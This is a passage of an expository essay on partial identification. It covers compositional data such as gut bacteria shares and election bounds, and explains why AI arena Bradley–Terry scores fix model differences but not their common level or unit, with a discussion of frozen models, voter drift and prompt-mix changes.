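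A stronger assumption, which Boussim calls parallel growth, also fixes the total. It is that each party's vote would have grown at the same rate in both groups of states. Democratic votes would then have risen by 20% to 60 and Republican votes would have fallen by 20% to 120, for a total of 180. The total in the comparison states stayed at 200, but the other states would have lost a tenth of their votes because they started with more Republican votes. If we assumed instead that the two totals moved in parallel, we would have expected no fall.

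Parallel growth is unlikely to hold exactly, so Boussim also derives bounds under a weaker assumption. For each party, the assumption is that without early voting, the 2008 ratio of its votes in the early-voting states to its votes in the comparison states would have stayed within the range of that ratio in all earlier elections in the data. If the ratio had always been between 0.40 and 0.45, and the party won 10 million votes in the comparison states in 2008, then without early voting it would have won between 4 and 4.5 million in the early-voting states. Adding up the lower ends for all the parties gives the lowest possible total, and adding up the upper ends gives the highest. Boussim proves that these bounds are sharp.

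Assuming exact parallel growth, Boussim estimates that early voting raised turnout by 4.4%, raised the Democratic share by 0.92 percentage points and lowered the Republican share by 1.17 points. The weaker assumption, applied to the elections from 1992 to 2004, puts the Democratic gain between 0.70 and 1.20 points and the Republican loss between 0.90 and 1.40 points. The direction of both effects therefore doesn't depend on parallel growth being exact.

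The usual 95% confidence interval for the Democratic gain is narrower, from 0.86 to 0.99 points, because millions of votes leave very little sampling error and the interval is calculated assuming parallel growth. The wider interval also depends on an assumption, that the range from four elections would have covered the fifth. If voters in Maryland and New Jersey responded differently to the 2008 candidates than their neighbours did, the true effect could lie outside the wider interval.

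### A probability distribution for the total

An interval doesn't show which of the totals inside it a researcher thinks are much more likely than others. A *Bayesian partially identified model* can, because it gives the unmeasured total a probability distribution. In Nixon and colleagues' version, a computer draws a set of shares that fits the sequencing data, draws a total from a distribution the researcher chose, and multiplies the two to get amounts. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results reflects both sampling error and uncertainty about the total.

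Suppose we give *T* a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. There is then a 95% chance that the total changed by less than a factor of two. With unlimited sequencing data, A's log-change has mean 0.415 and the same standard deviation. This gives an 80% probability that A rose and a 95% interval for its factor of 0.68 to 2.63, close to the bounds of 2/3 and 8/3.

That 80% depends heavily on the chosen distribution. A researcher who expected the total to halve, with the same standard deviation, would calculate from the same data only a 12% chance that A had risen. Reporting the probability without the distribution hides the assumption again.

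Unlike in most statistical models, the uncertainty in this one doesn't shrink towards zero as data accumulate, because more sequencing improves the estimate of the shares but adds no information about the total once the shares are known. Nixon and colleagues also prove a limited form of calibration. If the true totals follow the distribution the researcher chose, a 95% interval from the model contains the true value 95% of the time on average. If the true total is far from anything the researcher considered likely, the interval may well miss the true value.

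Nixon and colleagues tested the method on the gut bacteria they had grown in laboratory vessels. They had put 100 millilitres of stool mixture into vessels that held 400 millilitres, so they expected the bacteria to multiply about fourfold and centred the distribution on that figure. Without using the cell counts, the model detected every change that an analysis based on the counts had found, and it reported no false ones. The two standard programs had detected fewer than a fifth of the changes. The exact width of the distribution mattered little, but the researchers needed to know something about how the bacteria would grow.

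### Letting the shares suggest the total

Gu and colleagues combine a distribution for the total with the assumption that some parts stay the same. They call a system *sparse* if the most common log-change in the amounts is zero. The log-changes of the shares then have a peak at the value for unchanged parts, and *T* is the value that moves that peak to zero.

This doesn't require most of the parts to stay unchanged. If 40 species out of 100 stay the same and the other 60 change by widely varying amounts, the 40 still form the highest peak. In simulations, fewer than 5% of the method's discoveries were false, even when 65% of the parts had changed. Gu and colleagues also prove that its estimates converge to the true values as the sequencing gets deeper and the number of parts grows. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which says that no consistent estimator exists without an assumption about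 the total.

The position of the peak is uncertain, especially if the peak is broad or there are few parts. The method estimates this uncertainty both from the shape of the peak and by repeatedly resampling the data, then uses the larger estimate.

Gu and colleagues then tried the method on six real datasets. For three, researchers knew from laboratory tests or the experiment's design which parts had changed. For the other three, researchers had measured the totals, and an analysis using those measurements served as the standard.

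| Data | Standard | Real changes | Found | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene variants exposed to a toxin | Known changes | 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Pig stool with added *E. coli* | Known changes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mouse gut material with added bacteria | Known changes | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mice on diets with and without vitamin A | Measured totals | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Natural and restored wetlands | Measured totals | 10 | 1 | 0 |
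| People with and without Crohn's disease | Measured totals | 23 | 0 | 3 |

The modest results for the toxin experiment look better beside those of DESeq2, which found 21 of the 27 real changes in the same data but also reported 577 false ones. In the wetland data, the log-changes were too spread out to have a clear peak, and the method reported almost nothing, which is reasonable when the evidence is weak.

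In the more troubling Crohn's disease data, 23 of the 29 kinds of bacteria had changed, and the peak lay among those 23 rather than among the unchanged ones. Gu and colleagues describe their method as failing gracefully when its assumption is wrong, but all three changes it reported here were false.

They also argue that users can check the assumption by looking at the distribution of the log-changes. This is only a partial check, because users can see whether there is a clear peak but not whether the species in it stayed the same. A large group of species that all doubled would produce an equally clear peak. Telling these cases apart requires information beyond the shares, such as a measured total, an added standard or knowledge of the biology.

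### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Being told that the amount of A fell by up to a third or grew by up to 167% may seem unhelpful to someone who wants to know what happened to it. "A grew by 33%" looks like a much better answer.

But the estimate of 33% growth is so precise only because it is calculated as if the total didn't change. A biologist who believes that the total changed by at most a factor of 1.1 can report that A grew by between 21% and 47%, which is narrow enough for many purposes and leaves no doubt about the direction. If the biologist can't rule out that the total halved, they have no good reason to report 33% growth. Nixon and colleagues describe the original ALDEx2 and the tradition of compositional data analysis as opposite extremes. ALDEx2 allowed for no uncertainty about the total, while the compositional tradition in effect allows for unlimited uncertainty and so restricts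 researchers to questions about ratios. What researchers know about totals usually falls between these extremes.

A more serious problem is that someone has to choose how much uncertainty to allow, and the results can depend heavily on that choice. Gloor and colleagues reanalysed a study that compared normal yeast with yeast lacking one gene. ALDEx2 reported differences in 4,172 of 5,891 gene transcripts when it allowed for no uncertainty about the total. Allowing a standard deviation of 0.1 in the logarithm of the total removed more than half of these differences, and allowing 0.5 left only 205. Gloor and colleagues consider 4,172 differences biologically unrealistic, which seems plausible. But without a measured total for the yeast, they can't show how many of the discarded differences were real.

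Reporting each finding's breakdown point makes it harder to choose a convenient level of uncertainty, because readers can see how large a change in the total would overturn the finding. It also shows how accurately someone would need to measure the total. If a measurement accurate to within 20% showed no change, the total would have kept at least 80% of its size. That would be enough to conclude that A rose, since the conclusion requires the total to have kept only 75%. A measurement accurate only to within a factor of two would not be enough to tell whether A rose.

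## What arena scores determine and what they leave free

Arena scores have the same limitation as the shares of gut bacteria. They determine the differences between AI models but not a shift common to all of them, and unlike the shares, they also don't determine the size of a point. The absolute quantity at issue is how much the quality of one model's answers, as voters judge it, changed from one year to the next. Votes are a much better measure of how often one model's answers beat another's than of this change.

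### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model one score and relates the scores to votes with a single formula:

log-odds that A beats B = score of A − score of B

If two models have the same score, each wins half the votes between them. If one model's score is higher by 1 on a natural-log scale, its odds of winning are about 2.7 to 1, so it wins about 73% of the votes.

Arena originally used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. In December 2023, Arena switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once. The fit finds the scores that would make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each AI model. The order of the votes doesn't matter, because the method assumes each AI model's performance stays the same.

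Suppose A beats B in 64 votes out of 100, and B beats C by the same margin. Each result gives odds of 1.78 to 1. Multiplying them gives odds of 3.16 to 1 for A over C, or 76%, before anyone has compared the two. If voters then compare A with C and A wins only 70 votes out of 100, no three scores can match all three results. The best fit predicts 62% for A over B, 62% for B over C and 72% for A over C, which makes each model's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins.

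Such a compromise depends on how much weight each pair of models gets. In July 2025, Arena (then called LMArena) began weighting battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). Arena may show voters new and leading models more often than others. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that the weighting keeps the scores unbiased however often the site samples each model.

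Arena publishes its scores in Elo-like points. The gap between two models' scores is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds that the higher-scoring model wins a vote. A 100-point gap means odds of 10^(100/400), or 1.78 to 1, so the higher-scoring model should win 1.78/2.78 = 64% of votes. A 120-point gap means odds of 2 to 1, and a 400-point gap means 10 to 1.

### Where the published level comes from

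Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* turns a Bradley–Terry score into an Elo rating by multiplying it by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and adding an arbitrary constant. Adding another 50 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so we could not tell which level was right even with unlimited votes.

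Arena says it multiplies the fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1000 to get its scores, which it calls "a purely cosmetic transformation". (The results are Elo points only if the coefficients are base-10 logarithms.) Adding 1000 doesn't determine which model scores 1000, because all the coefficients can still rise or fall by the same amount without changing the fit. Arena also describes an optional penalty on large coefficients, partly to make the solution unique. If the penalty is based on the squares of the coefficients, they average zero, so the scores average 1000. The centred log-ratio also sets the average to zero.

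The public leaderboard appears to use a different level. In a worked example, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduced the open-source code behind the leaderboards, gives a March 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 1098. In a copy of the public leaderboard on Hugging Face from about April 2025, an experimental version of the model with the same date scores 1440. If both scores used the same level, the experimental version would beat the preview in 88% of votes. The scores come from different sets of votes, but most of the 342-point gap is much more likely to be due to a difference in level. Arena's descriptions of its method do not name a reference model that fixes the public level.

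### Scores as a composition

Bradley–Terry scores are mathematically equivalent to a composition. To see why, let the scores be *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ in natural logarithms, and define the *strength* of model *i* as *w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ). The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes:

P(*i* beats *j*) = *w*ᵢ / (*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ)

Dividing each strength by *W*, the sum of all the strengths, gives the shares *p*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ/*W*. These shares are positive and add up to one, so they form a composition. Adding a constant *c* to every score multiplies both *W* and every strength by exp(*c*), so the shares stay the same.

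Conversely, taking logarithms of the shares recovers the scores up to an additive constant, because the logarithm of a share is *s*ᵢ − log *W* and log *W* is the same for every model. The composition therefore contains everything in the scores except their level.

The centred log-ratio of a share is therefore (*s*ᵢ − log *W*) − (*s̄* − log *W*) = *s*ᵢ − *s̄*, where *s̄* is the average score. In other words, scores centred on their mean are exactly the centred log-ratios of the composition. For example:

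| Model | Arena score | Strength relative to C | Share | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1200 | 3.16 | 53% | +100 |
| B | 1100 | 1.78 | 30% | 0 |
| C | 1000 | 1.00 | 17% | −100 |

Much of what statisticians have proved about proportions therefore applies to arena scores. Suppose two chatbots, A and B, start with equal scores, and a year later A wins two thirds of the votes between them. As with the two species in the gut, the result doesn't show whether A improved or B got worse. But A now leads by 120 points, so at least one of them must have moved by 60 points or more.

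A biologist can count the bacteria in a gut, but nobody can measure the sum of the strengths, *W*, separately, because it is not an amount of anything that exists outside the votes. To find the common shift, an evaluator needs an outside reference or an assumption about one of the models.

Arena scores also differ from shares of bacteria, which come directly from the counts, because they depend on the assumption that one number per model explains all the votes. This assumption can be tested because 129 models form 8,256 possible pairs but have only 128 independent differences between scores. For some pairs, it is wrong.

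### Linking two leaderboards

LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the leaderboard, lists a top score of about 1528 in October 2026. The top score in the April 2025 copy was 1440. The difference represents 88 points of progress in eighteen months only if both leaderboards used the same baseline. The later scores also include an adjustment for answer style, which makes them harder to compare with the earlier ones.

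Suppose one leaderboard is fitted only to votes from 2025 and another only to votes from 2026, and no model appears on both. The best 2025 model, A, scores 1300, and the best 2026 model, D, scores 1400. D's lead over A is then 100 + *T*, where *T* is the unknown shift between the two scales. Since *T* can be any number, the votes are consistent with D beating A at any rate above 0% and below 100%.

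Now suppose a frozen model, X, appears on both leaderboards and scores 1200 in 2025 and 1150 in 2026. If X's standing with voters did not change, 50 points must be added to every 2026 score to make it comparable with the 2025 scores. D's score becomes 1450, 150 points above A's, so D should beat A in 70% of votes.

This is the same kind of normalisation assumption as "B did not change", and it may fail if voters come to expect more from the same answers. If X's standing could have moved by up to 30 points in either direction, D's lead is between 120 and 180 points and its win rate is between 67% and 74%. Sampling error in X's two scores also affects every comparison between the years. If each score has a standard error of 5 points, the standard error of the shift is about 7 points, and extra votes comparing A or D with models other than X do little to reduce it.

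With several shared models, we can test whether any of them moved. Suppose five of them imply shifts of 50, 46, 53, 49 and 110 points. If the standard errors are about 7 points, the 110 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smallest and largest shifts differ by 64 points, so if sampling error is negligible, at least one of the five models must have moved by 32 points or more. It was probably the fifth, assuming most of the models stayed where they were. As with housekeeping genes, the test would miss any movement common to all five.

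Arena had its own linking problem in 2023, when it had combined votes for the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When Arena separated them, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which implies that the March version should win 57% of votes between them. But the March version had left the site in late June, so the two had faced different voters and partly different opponents. Voters might have preferred the older version, or the prompts and voting habits might have changed. Arena brought the March version back to collect new votes, including direct comparisons with the June version. After 1,000 new votes, it still did well against other models, which suggests that its high score was not only due to earlier voting conditions.

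Arena now links scores across time mostly by fitting votes from different dates together. Two models that were never matched against each other can still be compared through shared opponents or a longer chain of opponents. Votes on retired models still help to estimate the scores of the remaining models, according to the LMArena changelog. But Arena may retire a model when a newer one in the same series appears, so comparing models released years apart can require several links. If each link adds an independent standard error of 7 points, four links give a standard error of 14. If a shift in voters' standards instead adds 7 points in the same direction at each link, the error after four links is 28.

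Arena publishes its past leaderboards as a dataset, which makes it easy to compare two dates. The scores of models on both leaderboards may agree partly because both include the same old votes. A proper test would fit scores to each period's votes separately.

An evaluator can also plan for linking from the start. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) presents a benchmark in which AI models debate the answers to exam questions. It includes 5,500 stored debates among eleven reference models, and each new model debates only models from that set. Only one of the 55 pairs of reference models had a result that contradicted the overall ranking, and only slightly. Cao and Zhao therefore argue that a new model that beats one reference model and loses to another probably lies between them. This gives a range instead of an exact score, and it doesn't require the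 models to be evenly spaced.

Leaderboards for different tasks also need linking. *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) criticises rating systems that don't allow meaningful comparisons across tasks. A model that scores 1400 for coding and 1350 for writing is not necessarily better at coding, because each leaderboard has its own baseline. Even if the two leaderboards share every model, linking them requires assuming that at least one model is equally good at both tasks, and it is hard to say what "equally good" would mean.

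### How much quality is in a point?

Even if we knew the common shift, we would not know how much better a model's answers must be for it to gain 100 points. We can see why with a *random-utility model*, a standard way of explaining inconsistent choices. It treats a voter's impression of an answer as the AI model's average quality plus random noise, which varies with the voter, the prompt and the particular answer. The voter picks the answer that makes the better impression.

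If the noise has a normal distribution, the win rate depends only on this ratio, as Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, show:

(quality of A − quality of B) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each impression, and ρ is the correlation between the noise in the two impressions. The Bradley–Terry model uses a slightly different distribution, but its score gap is also a quality gap divided by noise, so the votes stay the same if the quality gap and the noise both double.

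Equal score gaps in two different years may therefore reflect different gaps in quality. Suppose the gap between two models grew from 100 points to 120. The quality gap may have grown by a fifth, or it may have stayed the same while voters became less erratic. If the noise in the votes rose or fell by at most a factor of 1.25, the quality gap in the second year was between 0.96 and 1.5 times its earlier size. It grew, provided the noise did not fall by a sixth or more.

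The unit can also differ between kinds of prompts. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a category of expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total and separate models more sharply. Differences in quality may be larger on such prompts, or voters who write them may judge answers more consistently. We can't tell which from the votes alone.

Even how ties are counted affects the unit. Suppose 48% of voters prefer A, 32% prefer B and 20% call it a tie. Counting ties as half wins gives A 58% and a lead of 56 points, but leaving them out gives A 60% and a lead of 70 points. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from a new kind of battle that produces no ties and has longer, harder prompts on average, and it warned that scores might shift slightly. Such a change could widen some gaps between scores even if every model's answers stayed the same.

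Two shared models can fix both the level and the unit if we assume that neither model's quality changed, much as the freezing and boiling points of water once fixed the Celsius scale. In the earlier example, X scored 1200 in 2025 and 1150 in 2026. If a second frozen model, Y, scored 1100 and then 1000, the gap between X and Y grew from 100 points to 150, so each 2026 point is worth two thirds of a 2025 point. D's 250-point lead over X in 2026 becomes 167 points on the 2025 scale, which puts D at 1367, only 67 points above A. By the standards of 2025 voters, D should beat A in 59% of votes rather than 70%.

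With only X and Y, we cannot tell whether the unit or one of the two models changed. A third shared model would let us check, since its scores should fit the same conversion.

### A new version against the old one

The unit can differ even between pairs of models on the same leaderboard. In an example from the economist Gerard Debreu, someone chooses between two recordings of the same piece of music. The recordings are so alike that a small advantage in one is easy to notice and decides most choices. Choosing between either recording and something entirely different depends more on taste. Two versions of one chatbot could be like the two recordings. If each voter reacts to the versions' shared habits the same way in both, much of the noise cancels (a high ρ in the formula), and the better version wins more often than the scores imply.

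Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at the votes, they sorted the pairs of models into four groups: versions of one model, different sizes from one generation, other models from the same laboratory, and unrelated models. They then jointly fitted the scores and a multiplier for each group, which scales the log-odds implied by the score gap. Unrelated pairs have a multiplier of 1 by definition.

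| Relation between the two models | Number of pairs | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes from one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from the same laboratory | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 on the score gap raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. Meta's Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of the 7,797 votes between it and the smaller Llama 3 8B that were not ties, but the two models' results against the same other opponents imply only 60.3%. In points, the larger model leads by 105 in direct votes and by 73 when we infer its lead from other opponents.

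The evidence for some effect is good, but its size is less certain. The multipliers stayed above 1 when Bakshi and colleagues changed the mix of prompts, allowed each model a separate score every week, or left out the weeks after a model's launch. Counting ties as half wins, as Arena's own fit does, lowered them to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, they were 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. That set is too small to be convincing for each group separately, but across the groups together, the multipliers fit it better than the plain model does. The data also don't establish that correlated noise is the cause, because the same pattern could arise if voters disagree about features that related models share.

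The leaderboard's order barely changes when Bakshi and colleagues correct for relatedness between models. Scores move by 2.2 points on average and by at most 8, and no two versions or sizes of the same model swap places. Votes between unrelated models largely determine the scores because they make up about 89% of all votes.

Claims about a new version are more prone to error. A developer who uses the leaderboard to infer how often the new version beats the old one will usually get a figure too close to 50%. On votes that Bakshi and colleagues held out of the fit, the log-odds between related models were about 9% larger than plain scores predicted. This gap is much smaller than 37%, partly because it covers all related models and partly because votes between related models also affect the plain scores.

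A developer can also overstate a gain. If voters prefer its new version to the old one 65% of the time, it might announce a gain of 108 points. But some of that lead may exist only because the two versions are easy to compare, and the lead could be smaller when both are measured against other companies' models. The lead between the Llama models was 105 points in direct votes but 73 points when measured through other opponents.

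Direct votes between the new version and the old one are the best evidence of how often the new one wins. In simulations based on their fit, Bakshi and colleagues found that about 260 direct votes give the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. When they spread the votes over other opponents instead, the estimate stayed about 2.5 points off no matter how many votes they added. The remaining error comes from assuming that the same unit applies to every pair.

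Related models also complicate the comparison with compositions. If a model's share is also the chance that someone picks its answer when all the answers are offered, adding another answer should not change the odds between the existing ones. Bakshi and colleagues tested this by asking four AI judges to choose among three answers. When the third answer came from a close relative of one of the other two models, it took votes mostly from that relative, which raised the unrelated model's odds against the relative by about 10%. When they compared odds within individual prompts, the increase was only about 3% and could have been zero. Some of the overall effect may therefore come from related models doing well on the same prompts.

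### When winning is the point

Arena scores are still meaningful. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, which is sceptical of most measures of AI progress, accepts that Bradley–Terry strengths can be a ratio scale of winning odds. Zero on this scale is the strength of a player that always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles its odds of winning against every opponent. The published scores are not themselves a ratio scale, so a model with 1400 points is not twice as good as one with 700. Instead, a lead of about 120 points corresponds to twice the strength.

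For some purposes, only the odds of winning matter. A company choosing between two chatbots for people like Arena's voters may only need to know which one they will prefer and how often, not whether a 64% win rate reflects a small improvement that everyone notices or a large one that many people miss. Chess is similar, because playing strength is nearly the same thing as the ability to win games.

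The essay's objection is that most tasks are not contests. A model that scores higher than another on a coding test 99.9% of the time has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but that doesn't mean it is a thousand times better at coding. If both models write code that fails, the winner's code may fail only slightly less badly. Even in chess, where the best computers essentially never lose to people, it would be odd to conclude that the computers are infinitely better, because they win mainly by avoiding the clear mistakes that people make.

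A ratio scale also doesn't remove the common shift, because multiplying every strength by the same number leaves all winning odds unchanged. We can say that one model is twice as strong as another on the same leaderboard, but to say that the best model is twice as strong as last year's, we need a link between the two years, such as win rates against the same named opponent. If the best model of 2025 had even odds of beating frozen model X, and the best model of 2026 has 2-to-1 odds of beating it, those odds have doubled. We can state that change without choosing a level for the leaderboard or deciding how much quality a point represents. But to credit the whole change to the newer model, we would need to know that voters in both years judged similar prompts by similar standards.

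## Frozen models as references while judges and prompts change

Biologists cannot count on any species in a gut to stay the same from one month to the next, so some add a foreign bacterium to their samples as a standard. AI evaluators can more easily get a standard by using a frozen model. A file of published weights is still the same model a year later, and companies that keep their weights private often offer dated versions that they promise not to change, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0613. Evaluators can test these models year after year alongside new ones.

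Absolute change here means how much the quality of AI answers has changed by a fixed standard. A frozen model helps to measure this only if other conditions also stay the same, or if we can tell how they changed. People may ask it different questions or judge its answers differently. Its answers can also change while its weights stay the same, because they depend on the system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's message) and on the software that runs the model. Arena lets developers choose the system prompt for their models. In August 2026, Arena changed the scores of two image models to reflect their developer's own service instead of another company's.

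### What the "both are bad" button measures

Arena's "both are bad" button seems to avoid the limits of comparison, because a voter who presses it rejects both answers outright. But the vote also depends on the voter's threshold, which Chen and colleagues call *r*. If the voter perceives the answers' qualities as *q*_A and *q*_B, the voter presses the button when

max(*q*_A, *q*_B) < *r*

If the two answers have qualities of 5 and 6 and the voter's threshold is 7, the voter rejects both, and would still reject both if all three numbers rose by 2. The button is therefore also a relative measurement, because it compares the better answer with the voter's standard, which acts like a third competitor.

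Frozen models can reveal changes in voters' standards. If the same two models keep giving answers of the same quality but voters reject them more often, the voters must have become harder to satisfy.

### The same models, judged more harshly

Chen and colleagues looked for such a change in Arena's votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They classed 106 of the site's 129 models as frozen, of which 33 were dated versions from developers and 73 had published weights. They left out the other 23 because their names could refer to a model that changed. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of frozen models.

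For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), which is fast for a share that averaged 17.1% over the period. Few pairs stayed on the site throughout, so the estimate combines many pairs that overlap in time. As a simpler check, Chen and colleagues compared May to October 2023 with February to August 2024 for the fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

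Voters' choices between the two answers changed much less than the share of "both are bad" votes. In 2024, when people cast 92% of the votes, those who picked a winner chose the model with the higher Bradley–Terry score 66.5% of the time, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. The 95% interval includes changes of up to 1.9 points in either direction over those seven months, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

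The choices were less stable in 2023. The stronger model's share of wins fell 9.4 percentage points below its May level, then settled 4 to 6 percentage points below it. This may mean little, since there were few votes and models at first. If the drop was real, it would have affected arena scores, since a fall from 71% to 66% would shrink the gap between two frozen models from 156 arena points to 115.

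### Harder questions, different settings or a new page

More rejections could also mean that people were asking harder questions. Adjusting for the published labels of each prompt's language, subject and difficulty, and for conversation length, lowered the trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. Among easy English prompts without follow-up messages, the trend was 1.30. The published votes do not include the text of the prompts, so questions could have become harder in ways the labels don't capture. If such hidden features changed in a similar way to the recorded ones, the two together would have to account for about twelve times as much of the variation in votes as the recorded ones do alone to explain the whole trend.

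The settings of frozen models are harder to check. Chen and colleagues used answer length as a rough sign of changed settings, because a new system prompt or length limit would often affect it. Answer length was stable for only eight of the 40 models they checked. Answers from Llama 3 70B, which has published weights, grew by 5.9% a month, while those from Claude 3 Opus shrank by 3.2% a month. When both models in a pair had stable lengths, rejections still rose, but more slowly, by 1.16 points a month. Changes in settings may therefore explain part of the main trend, although these pairs also cover different dates.

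Arena's programmers changed the voting page 56 times during the period, and eleven of those changes were substantial. Rejections kept rising between changes, by 1.03 to 2.61 points a month depending on how finely Chen and colleagues divided the period. Across all 28 versions of their analysis, the monthly rise was between 0.97 and 2.61 points. The evidence that rejections rose is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

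A change in who votes does not fully explain the rise either. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters for at least a month, and individual voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. (They identified voters by network address, so some may be several people.) Newcomers also started out harsher. They were 1.25 points more likely to reject the same pair for each month later that they first voted. But meeting a strong model in one battle did not make voters harsher in the next, which suggests that standards rise with long experience of AI rather than in response to the last answer someone saw.

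### Subtracting the drift

If voters' standards rise equally for all models, an evaluator can measure the rise on some frozen models and subtract it from the results of others. Chen and colleagues tested this on eighteen frozen models with at least 10,000 votes each. Seventeen of them would have seemed to get worse if each model's rejections were tracked separately. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted this drift from the model's results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a clear upward trend and one had a clear downward trend, so the correction works better on average than for individual models.

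The test is good evidence that the drift was common to the models, but not that it came from the voters. The subtraction would have worked just as well if prompts had become harder for every frozen model, or if Arena had run all of them with worse settings. Attributing the drift to the voters therefore depends on the separate checks of prompts, settings and the voting page.

If rejections of the frozen pair rose because voters became stricter, we can estimate how much AI answers improved by an unchanging standard. The share of all battles in which voters rejected both answers went from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, which alone would suggest no improvement. Over the same period, rejections of the frozen pair rose by 17.8 points. Subtracting that rise from 20.6% suggests that voters with the standards of May 2023 would have rejected both answers in only about 3% of the August 2024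 battles.

Subtracting percentage points is crude when a share is so close to zero. Suppose instead that the quality of the better answer is normally distributed across battles. If rejections of a frozen pair rose by 17.8 points from 19.4%, the threshold rose by 0.54 standard deviations. Moving the threshold back by that amount lowers the August 2024 figure from 20.6% to about 9%. The estimated improvement therefore depends on how we convert rejections into quality, but both methods indicate that answers became much better.

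Head-to-head votes also favor newer models. Chen and colleagues calculate that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023, counting ties as half wins.

Frozen models still have to answer new prompts, so Chen and colleagues suggest using saved answers to saved prompts as a stricter reference. An evaluator could show voters the same 2023 answers every year, so only the voters and the voting page could change. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking voters separately each time which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable.

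They do not recommend always removing the drift, because if people now need more from AI than they did in 2023, a measure of their satisfaction should reflect that. They therefore advise platforms to publish one figure based on a fixed standard and another based on current standards.

### A higher bar or closer scrutiny

We cannot tell from the votes whether people raised their threshold or began to read the answers more carefully. If they notice more flaws and therefore lower both *q*_A and *q*_B by one point, the formula gives the same result as if they had raised *r* by one point.

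If votes became harsher because people raised their threshold, the answers they accepted in 2023 were as good as they seemed, but people later wanted more. If people instead became more careful, they had missed mistakes in some of those answers, and the later, harsher votes are more accurate.

We might expect more careful voters to pick the stronger model more often, but voters in 2024 did not. This is weak evidence that their threshold rose, since more careful voters could also find extra flaws equally in both answers. Chen and colleagues suggest settling the question with answers whose flaws are known. If people noticed a planted mistake more often each year, they would be reading more carefully. If they noticed it equally often but rejected the answer more often, their threshold would have risen.

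The cause of the drift is also uncertain. Voters getting used to better AI is a plausible explanation, but the average score of the models on Arena rose almost linearly with time (a correlation of 0.99), so Chen and colleagues cannot separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that grew over the same months. Their data end in August 2024 and cover only people who chose to compare chatbots on Arena. Voters elsewhere, or in 2026, may be becoming harsher at a different rate or not at all.

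### New prompts and retired models

Changes in the prompts can alter a frozen model's score even if voters' standards do not change. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Arena's prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% by January 2025. A frozen model that is good at English but poor at Russian would lose more often in 2025 than in 2023, although it would answer any given prompt as well as before.

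This is a particular problem for models that have left the site, because their votes come only from the old prompts. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating four models on two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. The first thousand battles mostly used the first kind, and the next thousand mostly used the second. Removing D halfway through changed the final ranking. Singh and colleagues chose the win rates themselves, so the simulation shows that retiring models can distort a ranking, but not how much it distorts Arena's.

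They also found that Arena had almost stopped showing voters 205 of 243 public models, while its official list of retired models contained only 47. In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly, and its current policy is to list them all publicly. Arena's reweighting can correct for uneven numbers of votes across pairs of models, but it cannot supply votes on prompts that a retired model never answered.

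Arena shows some models far more often than others. Singh and colleagues found that on some days in early 2025, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Arena answered that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give visitors a better experience. Extra battles make a model's score more precise, but they also give its developer more visitor prompts to learn from.

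Arena itself can also change the mix of prompts. In March 2026, it began turning a tenth of ordinary one-to-one chats into battles between two models, without ties, and in May it began counting them. These battles start partway through a conversation and more often involve coding or detailed instructions. Arena found that people favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if the same company had made the model that wrote the earlier replies. It added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry fit.

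Terms like these correct only the biases that someone has thought to look for. An evaluator can check more broadly by fitting the frozen models' scores separately to the old and new kinds of battle. If the gaps between models differ across the two fits by more than sampling error, the two kinds of battle measure different things. But if the new battles make every model look worse by the same amount, the gaps will stay the same.

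### Models chosen or trained for the votes

Developers can also adapt their models to Arena. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private model versions that Meta tested on the site shortly before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. A developer that tests many versions can release the one with the highest score, though that version may have scored highest by chance rather than because it is the best.

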